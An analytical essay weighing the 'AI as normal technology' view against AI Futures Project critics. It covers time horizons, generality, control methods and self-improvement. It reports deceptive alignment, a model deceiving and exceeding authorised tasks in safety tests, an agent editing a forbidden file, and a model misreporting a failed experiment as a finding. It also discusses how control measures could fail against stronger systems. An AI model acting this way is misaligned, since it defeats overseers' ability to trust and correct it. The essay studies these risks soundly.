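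Narayanan and Kapoor's plan is easier to carry out if AI never becomes much more capable than people who use AI, and they expect it won't. A human can hardly improve on a chess computer's moves, but they think this is because chess rewards fast calculation and most real work doesn't. Where a real task needs superhuman speed, as in parts of nuclear reactor control, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people control the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor also think trained humans are already close to the limit at forecasting events such as elections and at persuading people to act against their own interests, and they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better at either.

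The AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit of ability at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed the best possible forecasters. Researchers then identified "superforecasters", who did better, and later improved on their results by combining many people's forecasts. The project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, with less room for improvement than a field like energy generation. It disagrees more firmly with the claim that intelligence is too vague to compare. Nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and the project expects the gap between future AI and humans to be that obvious.

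The distinction between capability and power still holds despite this objection, because even a highly capable system can do little without access to money, machines or people. But some capabilities, most clearly persuasion, help a system get that access. If a model persuades an employee to hand over a password, it gains power that nobody decided to give it.

The prediction about persuasion is more important than its place in the essay suggests, and there is little evidence for it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the people being persuaded in existing tests have little at stake. In one test, they stood to lose a £20 bonus, which went to charity. That is a good reason to distrust claims that AI is already dangerously persuasive, but it is weak evidence about what a better model could do.

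### When people grant authority

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give an AI system authority in steps, as it proves itself in use. Suppose somebody tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. A system that takes orders too literally would fail in minor ways like this long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology rather than a matter of luck.

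An AI system might behave well only until it has power. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and it would defeat a step-by-step process because the system would pass every early test. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and they treat it as an important engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model, which no employer can do with a human recruit, and progress in AI improves both deception and its detection. A deceptive system that still gets through will face the same financial controls, security measures and safety rules that constrain people.

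This reply works best when testers are about as capable as the system they test, and the AI Futures Project doubts that they will stay so. The project also expects AI to be given the most important authority before any product reaches a customer. AI companies use their newest models in their own research, and Anthropic estimates that AI, under human supervision, already led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026. A hospital can refuse to buy a model that did badly elsewhere, but inside an AI company, the people who decide how far to trust the model are often those in a hurry to build the next one.

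### Whether poor control is bad for business

Narayanan and Kapoor think firms will keep control of AI mostly out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. Their main evidence comes from four developers of self-driving cars.

| Company | Approach to safety | Outcome by early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cautious deployment, voluntary openness | Led the field in safety, and ahead of Cruise commercially |
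| Cruise | More aggressive deployment | Worse safety record, lost its licence, about to shut down |
| Tesla | Aggressive, often accused of testing on its customers | Lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators, cost still unclear |
| Uber | Notoriously lax | Had to sell its self-driving unit |

Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety caused much of this pattern. Cruise fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its licence, and safety problems also contributed to Uber's failure. Regulators helped without imposing heavy regulation. Several agencies set standards and collected evidence, and every company knew it could lose its permission to operate.

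Four companies are a small sample, and Tesla doesn't clearly fit. The comparison also comes from an industry in which failures are easy to see. When a self-driving car hits someone, people know whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a counterexample. The algorithms that choose what users see are a kind of AI, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely on them more heavily. Critics have blamed these systems for many social harms, but researchers still dispute which harms they cause, so the companies have faced few consequences. Carmakers also work under safety expectations that took a century to develop. In the car's early decades, people didn't think safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

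Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. This is a large concession, because it means market pressure will keep AI under control in some industries but not in others, and nobody knows the proportions.

The AI Futures Project's emphasis on the boldest adopters leads to the opposite prediction, that firms that drop human checks will push their rivals to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this pattern in garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation, where companies competed by neglecting safety. They argue that companies could do this because other people bore the cost, and that the race ended in each industry when regulation made the companies bear it themselves. They expect regulation to work for AI too, one industry at a time.

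Regulators may act too late if AI is adopted very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this possibility, and answered in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no rules prevented it. They also admit that a careless company could be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would not make up for the harm it caused. For example, an AI agent that ran on almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They see this as a reason not to let any one company become so dominant.

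Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their argument because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that they think need a separate analysis. This is a reasonable limit for an essay, but armed forces are one of the three groups whose adoption matters most in the AI 2027 scenario. An army has no customers to lose and no licence for a regulator to revoke, and secrecy makes its failures hard to trace. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about every commercial use of AI, they haven't answered this part of the critics' case.

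### Specifying and overseeing

If firms keep control of AI, human work will shift towards telling it what to do and checking that it does it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this shift to industrialisation. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution were manual labour, while factory workers today spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and checking quality. Specifying a task is also more work than it sounds, as people find when they hire an outside firm to write software.

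*AI as Normal Technology* favours controlling AI with methods that engineers already use on other complex systems. An operator can give an AI system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible and have it stop automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. A simple, reliable AI can monitor a more capable but less reliable one. The paper doesn't expect a person to approve every action, because that would remove most of the benefit of automation. Either the person would start approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor would win.

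A critic could say that the point about competitors applies to these lighter methods too, since monitoring costs money and restricted access makes an agent less useful. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that firms will always be tempted to let AI complete larger tasks end to end, which makes its work harder to follow and control, but they expect the added risk to hold firms back. However, a firm has to notice a risk before it can respond to it, and the software firm in He and colleagues' study cut human review without good evidence about what it was giving up. It may have given up very little, and because software changes are usually easy to reverse, a software firm can find out by trying without much risk.

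The AI Futures Project has a different worry, more about ability than incentives. It agrees that these controls are valuable while AI is close to the human level, and in its own scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. It accepts that the controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But it thinks they would fail against a much stronger system, as ordinary password hygiene fails against a hostile state's intelligence service.

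Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the overseers will have AI as well. This works only if oversight improves at least as fast as the systems it covers, which depends partly on the task. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows oversight at its easiest. A proof checker tested each step mechanically, so the researcher didn't have to trust the agents or follow all of their reasoning. People still had to make sure that the formal statement being proved was Fermat's theorem. A defender of the normal-technology view can point to an almost perfect division of labour, in which a person specifies the task, AI carries it out and a simple tool checks the result. A critic can answer that one person directed work on a scale that used to need a large team, and that no such checker exists for a business plan or a military operation.

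### How long a task AI can finish

The time horizon is the best-known measure of unaided work. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains how its researchers calculate it. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts the same tasks, six times each. The researchers fit a curve that shows how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for humans. In its simplest form the curve is

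P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, b sets how steeply success falls, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. If t = h, the fraction in the brackets is 1 and P is 1/2.

A time horizon of 40 hours therefore means a 50% chance of success on a task that would take a person a working week. If b = 1, the same system would reach 80% success only on tasks of up to 10 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes. Few people would let a system act unchecked if it failed half the time, so these higher success rates matter when deciding how much authority to give it. METR reports 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

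The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do every eight-hour job, because the human testers start each task without background knowledge, much like a new employee, and an experienced employee would often need less time.

Time horizons grew quickly in 2026. The longest on record in January was about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, guessed then that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, a newer model had already reached about 12 hours.

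*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's latest results, from a set of tasks that includes much longer ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on a report in The Information, the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling every 3.6 months. Going from five hours to forty takes three doublings, or about eleven months at that rate, so the figures are consistent even though they come from different sets of tasks.

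The trend is more certain than any single estimate. The 12-hour estimate had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours because the older set had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, adjusted the analysis for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were consistently off by as much as people differ from one another.

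A steady doubling in task length might not mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth is less impressive than it looked, but there is less reason to discount the growth of 2026, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises by roughly the same amount each time task length doubles.

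### Long tasks and real jobs

Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and can be scored by a program. Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results. Still, METR now rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

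Tests on real office work support the same conclusion. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models that lead Epoch's combined index of benchmark results.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, according to figures OpenAI published on its own research, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Two months earlier, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI had announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would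 take a skilled researcher a few days. These claims are compatible, since a system that can do some tasks lasting several days may still fail at many shorter ones.

Naam (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculating that at 80% success, estimates based on METR's chart give task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI recorded internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high on the same comparison. Naam also discusses objections, including that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be well ahead of both. Impossible tasks would lower success at every length, so they could explain part of the gap, but it would take a great many of them to explain a factor of 33.

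How much these failures matter depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and the researcher redoes the task by hand whenever the agent fails. If checking takes ten minutes, as it might on an easily verified task, the researcher spends an average of about 1 hour 47 minutes. If checking takes two hours, as it might on an open-ended task, the average rises to about 3 hours 37 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

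Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly claim to have predicted this, having argued in 2025 that the tasks that are easiest to measure are the least like professional work. OpenAI still describes people as setting research priorities and deciding whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. So its agents can do much more work unaided but have gained much less authority. The critics can reply that many AI research tasks are verifiable, so the companies they care about most are well placed to use such agents. They can add that agents are also getting better at judgement, from a low base.

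### Systems that exceed their authority

The relevant evidence on whether models have independent aims is how they behave when they could go beyond their instructions, not whether they can complete long tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model targeted a real software project, though the institute says no harm resulted.

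An AI agent can exceed its authority without having a goal of its own. For example, it might change a forbidden file to finish the job its user gave it. This differs from secretly working to avoid being replaced, where the agent pursues a goal other than the user's. Trouble staying within authorised tasks could be either kind of behaviour. The first is a problem even for someone who thinks talk of AI's own goals is confused, because it means a system can take authority that people didn't give it. That weakens the premise that people decide how much authority a system has when they deploy it.

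On the normal-technology view, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a success. A company tested its product, found that it was hard to control and kept it off the market, though no law required it to. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that developers already tested powerful models for deception as a standard part of safety evaluation, and deception was reportedly one reason Astra was not released. The critics can point out that a leading developer had a strong incentive to build a controllable model and still failed to do so. The tests detected Astra's deception, but a model that deceived more skilfully might have passed them.

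The case also provides little evidence of how OpenAI would act if caution put it at a serious disadvantage. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after it had planned to release the shelved one. A company that expected to lose its lead for a year would be much more tempted to release such a model anyway.

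## Generality: how much new work each new use of AI requires

METR, OpenAI and Epoch AI all tested agents on tasks that people had chosen and set up for them. Generality concerns how much of that setup is needed, meaning the development work people must do before a system can take on a new kind of task. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of computing as a "ladder of generality", where each step reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task.

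Suppose a firm wants to sort customers' complaints by subject. The work involved depends on which step of the ladder the firm can use.

| Step | What people supply for the new task |
|---|---|
| Special-purpose machine | A new device |
| Programmable computer | A program with rules for every kind of complaint |
| Machine learning | Thousands of complaints that people have already sorted |
| Large language model | A sentence or two of instructions |

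If a general system costs F to build and each use costs a further d, then n uses cost F + nd. A high score for generality means a small d. Electricity scores low because d stayed high even when the current was cheap. AI scores higher, and both sides agree that its d has fallen a lot. Many people imagine AGI as the highest level of generality, where d is about zero and nobody has to build applications. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will reach that level in most work that matters. The AI Futures Project thinks AI is already close to it, since people can fit AI into their work with hardly any effort.

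### Whether applications disappear

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that for some tasks, the new work required has almost vanished. Language models made it trivial to build a translation tool, and AlphaZero learned chess with little more than a description of the game and enough computing power. They think people generalise too quickly from such cases because they misread the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. They accept the lesson for AI methods but say it has never been close to true of products. The models that choose posts on social media have become steadily more general, yet the products around them can still contain on the order of a million lines of hand-written code.

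That example is dated because developers with the full set of AI tools produced about 17 times as many lines of code in Demirer and colleagues' study. An application may still need a million lines, but people may no longer have to write most of them.

AI can also do without a special application by using the software people already use. Until recently, an engineer had to write a program connecting a model to a database before the model could update customer records. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates those records and organises a calendar through the screen, as an office worker would. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while an earlier model scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. This is strong evidence for a smaller d, because one skill replaces thousands of separate connections, although a score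 of 72.6% means people still have to find many failures.

Most of what then remains of d is work other than programming. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in 2025 OpenAI was sending its own engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on a system that gives personalised advice about pesticides. The model presumably already had plenty of information about pesticides, but making it useful on a particular farm still took people on site.

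### What a test score measures

Narayanan and Kapoor think standard tests make models look more general than they are. They question the tests' construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people take it to measure. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, the entry test for American lawyers. But the exam gives too much weight to knowledge of the law, which a language model can recall, and too little to skills that are hard to test on a computer. AI companies can easily grade a model that sorts legal requests by area of law, but not one that prepares a court filing, because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the hard-to-grade tasks to matter most to the profession.

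They find the same weakness in forecasts. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. But the question defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, so a machine could reach it without replacing any physicists.

They think the only sure test is to build the application and try it out with professionals in realistic conditions. They say such trials usually find modest benefits and that AI mostly assists people rather than replacing them. They allow a few exceptions, such as copywriters and translators, who have lost a substantial number of jobs. Translation is also their example of an application that has become trivial to build. This exception fits the critics' account rather well, because AI began to replace people where a new use required almost no new work.

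Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI research to a climb in which every summit turns out to be a false one, and they regard moving the goalposts as a natural result of how hard it is to design tests. That may be true, but someone could use the same argument to dismiss any result. The safeguard is to take seriously the tests that come closest to what they asked for. Several now exist, and they use real paid work and human judges.

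### Reliability and the cost of checking

The capability-reliability gap adds to d because somebody has to make up for a system's errors. If a task has n steps and the system gets each one right with probability r, it completes the whole task correctly with probability rⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent finishes a 50-step task without error about 61% of the time. To reach 95%, it needs 99.9% per step. So a system that looks almost perfect in a demonstration can still be too unreliable to use in a long process.

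Much of the engineering in an AI product goes into closing this gap. Engineers restrict what the agent may do, add checks, and have it pass hard cases to a person. A clinic and a bank need different checks, so some of this work has to be done separately for each.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never notices its own errors. Better agents notice some of them, which improves reliability in every use at once. The rising time horizons measured by METR are a sign of this, at least on tasks with clear answers. The gap is a reason to expect d to fall more slowly than demonstrations suggest, but not a reason to expect it to stop falling.

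### Learning on the job

Even a reliable system lacks the unwritten knowledge of a firm's staff. This is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor call strong AGI a joint property of a system and its environment. The same model might handle nearly everything in a firm that records its decisions and gives the model access to its files, and very little in a firm that does neither. They add that the environment keeps changing, because automation moves people into other work and so changes what counts as "all economically valuable tasks", a common yardstick for AGI. They also doubt that people could tell, even afterwards, whether somebody had built AGI.

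This seems to explain why a laboratory can't certify strong AGI by itself. But human ability depends on the environment too. A new employee is not much use in the first week, but the firm only has to show them around, answer questions and correct mistakes. So the joint-property claim implies a large d only if teaching a job to AI takes much more work than teaching it to a person. That depends on data efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of experience.

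The AI Futures Project bases its reply on data efficiency, comparing self-driving cars with teenage learners, some of whom drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. The project sees no reason to assume that AI can't match or exceed human data efficiency, which it treats as a quantity to estimate in a forecast rather than a limit. It makes the same argument about knowledge of society. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and a sufficiently data-efficient AI might learn a lot from them.

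The comparison with the teenager can mislead, because a sixteen-year-old has had sixteen years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. This helps the critics in one respect, since it suggests that broad early training, which language models also get, makes later learning easier. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that models can already learn a limited set of tasks from a few examples in their instructions, but they doubt that any single breakthrough will extend this to all tasks.

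Recent tests support their doubt for now. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game, which measures whether AI gets better at a hard task by attempting it repeatedly. The results suggest that AI struggles to do so. Results from a second game are more favourable. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its runs at the hardest setting of Slay the Spire 2, a 2026 strategy game that models know less about than its predecessor. Top human players win about 95%. The model therefore carried a good deal of skill over to a newer game without any development work, though far less than the best players have. Employees rely both on carrying skill over and on learning from practice, which is a separate ability.

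For driving, a short calculation shows how many miles it takes to prove that a car is safe. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or one in about 83 million. If a new self-driving car were exactly as dangerous as the average driver, its chance of covering m million miles without a death would be

e^(−m/83)

If a company's cars were only as safe as the average driver, their chance of avoiding a fatal crash would fall to 5% at about 250 million miles. A company whose cars have driven that far without a death can therefore be fairly confident that they are safer than the average driver. The calculation doesn't depend on how quickly the cars learned to drive. Companies need fewer miles if they count minor crashes, which are more common, or use simulations, but they still need evidence that the cars are safe.

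Teenagers can get a licence after a short test because each new driver resembles millions of earlier ones, whose accident rates insurers know. A new AI driver doesn't have that record, so it needs more proof of safety. But once a company has proved one version safe, it can copy that version into every car it makes. Proving safety is a large task, but it belongs in F more than in d because a company does it once per version.

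Something similar holds for the knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can gain only by experimenting on people, as in drug trials or economic policy. A better scientist picks more promising drugs to test and so needs fewer trials. But the number of patients each trial needs depends on the size of the drug's effect and how much patients vary, regardless of who designs it. The critics are right that nobody has shown that AI's data efficiency can't improve, but they are less convincing when they treat every slow feedback loop as a sign of inefficient learning.

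### Forecasting and persuasion

A general system might also do far better than people at work they already do well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be uncommon, and they make two predictions that events could prove wrong. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, especially humans working in teams, and most of all teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

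Their reason is that both tasks have a high irreducible error, meaning mistakes that no forecaster or persuader could avoid because the outcome is partly chance. Forecasting gives this an exact form. Suppose that, on all the evidence available, an event has a chance q of happening, and a forecaster puts it at p. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the average score is

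(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first part depends on the forecaster. If q is 0.7, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and one who forecasts 0.8 scores 0.22. Narayanan and Kapoor hypothesize that trained teams have already made the first part small, and that even a far more capable AI could therefore reduce it only slightly.

The AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible, but points out that the best forecaster in a village loses to the best in a city, who loses to the best in the world, and that better methods beat all three. It adds that humans evolving on the savanna faced no selection pressure to win forecasting contests.

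Narayanan and Kapoor think this last argument misses their premise that human ability includes training, data and tools such as AI, and is not mainly biological. They never meant that the irreducible error was fixed, since better polls make elections easier for everyone to predict. In the formula, better polls move q towards 0 or 1 and shrink its second part. They claim that huge amounts of calculation don't help in forecasting as they do in chess, so a trained team with simple tools can extract nearly all the useful information from the evidence.

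The reply works against the savanna argument, but it creates another problem. If the humans in the comparison may use AI, any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in human ability, so AI can hardly win. The forecasting prediction mostly avoids this problem because it mentions only simple tools. The problem does affect the broader claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people who act with its help. A fairer test compares the AI alone with a person who uses the same AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess the person now adds almost nothing. If the same thing happened in forecasting, it would be odd to keep crediting the result to human ability.

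So far AI has not beaten the best forecasters, but it has come much closer. By 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had found that the best models did better than the median member of the public and trailed superforecasters by about 20%. A straight-line projection of the institute's data has the models matching superforecasters in mid-2027. Matching them wouldn't refute the prediction, which allows AI to equal trained humans. Both sides can expect models to approach the human level, but Narayanan and Kapoor's hypothesis implies that progress will flatten there, while the critics' implies that it won't. The projection can't settle this, because a straight line assumes that progress won't flatten.

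The evidence on persuasion bears less directly on the question. In a controlled experiment published in 2025, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-to-one debates when it had personal information about the other debater. That is a real advantage over ordinary people, but debaters lose nothing by changing their minds. Reports have also linked chatbots to several suicides, in which people did act against their most basic interest. We can't tell from those cases whether a trained human could have had the same influence, or whether the chatbot was persuading people rather than agreeing with them. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the harm chatbots do by flattering and agreeing with users had surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted had not happened.

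They also say they aren't sure how much allowance to make for "minor" human limitations, such as limited patience in persuasion. But patience may not be minor for a persuader. A swindler can work on only a few victims at a time, whereas a chatbot can talk to millions of people for as long as each will listen. AI could therefore become much more dangerous than any human persuader without being better in a single conversation, and the prediction as worded would still hold.

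### Proofs and paid work

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics, which has no irreducible error because a proof is either valid or not. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, according to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched that tier in July 2025. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859.

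Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would far outperform humans in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, with chess as their example. Mathematics is now a much more important example. They can fairly call a proof that people produced with AI an achievement of people with tools. But the human limitation they emphasise is speed, and slow calculation was hardly the only thing that had held mathematicians back for more than 160 years.

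Models perform unevenly even on tasks with clear answers. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the record-holder in mathematics trailed a competitor in software engineering. The difference was small, much smaller than the drop from mathematics to ordinary paid work.

One test of such work is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional labour, or about 25 hours each. An AI agent attempts each whole project, and human judges compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in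 which the AI's work is at least as good.

| Agent | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last three figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, which gives Fable 5 a slightly higher 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long job, so part of the rise came from human work rather than better models. Scaffolding is the kind of development work that Narayanan and Kapoor say won't go away. But developers can build it once and use it for many kinds of project,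 so it adds little to d.

Other results from 2026 are also low. The College Fix's *Far from human level* (2026) reported in July that popular models scored below 25% when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested them on job tasks from more than 50 industries.

Epoch AI's test of its own staff's work is smaller but gives a better idea of what goes wrong. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, from graphic design to planning research. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would, and had one attempt without help. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision.

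The models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgement. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented this as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch's graphic style. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who writes about AI at work, calls a newer model "almost" AGI, by a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer and excludes most actual jobs. Mollick writes that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. They are presumably also harder to guard against, so the time spent checking may fall more slowly than the number of mistakes.

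The Epoch test is strict in one way, because the models had no chance to revise their work in response to comments. Managers also send back new employees' first drafts for improvement. A model that needed one round of comments would already be very valuable, but the test would count it as a failure.

### Whether the gap is closing

Kapoor and colleagues' evidence for a growing gap includes expert reviewers' rejection of papers written by AI agents. They are right that the gap is growing in percentage points. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose by more than 90 points in 14 months, while the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose by 13 points in about eight months.

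However, the automation rate grew sixfold in those eight months, doubling about every three months, slightly faster than METR's time horizons. Scores on many tests rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest items remain. Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier were only about 5% in the summer of 2025. The freelance figures are what one would expect if paid work were following mathematics about a year behind, but also if AI were completing the easiest sixth of the projects and would soon slow down. They predate the strongest models of autumn 2026.

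Epoch's results are similarly ambiguous. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a February 2026 experiment in which one of Epoch's researchers tried to automate parts of the job, and AI failed every task. In October AI still failed every task on the list, but Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping the tasks that AI masters makes the average score understate AI's progress. The newer Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*) when Hong tested it in November, but it didn't meet the employee standard either.

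The reliability formula helps explain how models can meet 65% of the criteria but complete no tasks. Suppose each task has ten criteria, a result is acceptable only if it meets all ten, and a model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others.

| Criteria met on average | Tasks that meet all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Quality can improve for a long time before people can hand over much work to AI, and then a further small improvement lets them hand over much more. This favours the critics, because a low automation rate today is weak evidence that the rate will stay low. However, real criteria aren't independent, and models mostly fail those that need judgement. If models improve much more slowly on these than on the rest, AI could remain near 80% for years.

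AI companies improve models on verifiable tasks partly by letting them practise and scoring the results automatically. To do the same for graphic design or legal strategy, somebody first has to write criteria or pay experts to judge, which is new work for each kind of task. theahura's proposal to record people doing whatever AI can't yet do also requires new work for each kind of task. But an AI company does this work once and every customer benefits, so the work moves from d to F. This can make AI very general in practice even if nobody ever finds a method that learns everything by itself. The approach works only for skills that firms have in common, which probably include a designer's sense of proportion. A model will still have to learn at each firm which clients will reject a cluttered chart.

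## Self-improvement: whether AI can speed up its own development

In the last section's formula, F is the fixed cost of building a general system. Until recently, people did nearly all the research needed to build one. Self-improvement concerns how much of that research AI can do. Earlier technologies also helped make better versions of themselves. Machine tools cut the parts for more accurate machine tools, and engineers have long used computers to design the next generation of chips. But people worked out the improvements, so the pace depended on how many researchers there were and how quickly they had good ideas.

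A thinking machine might differ from past technologies. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's argument for expecting an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities would also design better machines than they could. Self-improvement therefore needs a score separate from generality. A model could do thousands of kinds of work and contribute nothing to its successor, while a model good only at AI research might change the forecast more than any other.

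### From delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion

People often call any help that AI gives to AI researchers "recursive self-improvement". In a September 2026 Substack note, Narayanan listed six developments and warned against equating any of them with the next. The example of a company that wants to make training its models cheaper helps to tell them apart.

| Development | What it would look like at the company |
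|---|---|
| Task delegation | A researcher asks AI to program an experiment, then checks the code |
| Task automation | AI programs and runs the experiment without help |
| Process automation | AI also chooses the experiments, interprets them and decides what to try next |
| Faster progress | Training costs fall faster than they used to |
| Recursive self-improvement | Cheaper training produces a better model, which then cuts costs faster still |
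| Intelligence explosion | The cycle keeps accelerating until AI is far beyond human ability |

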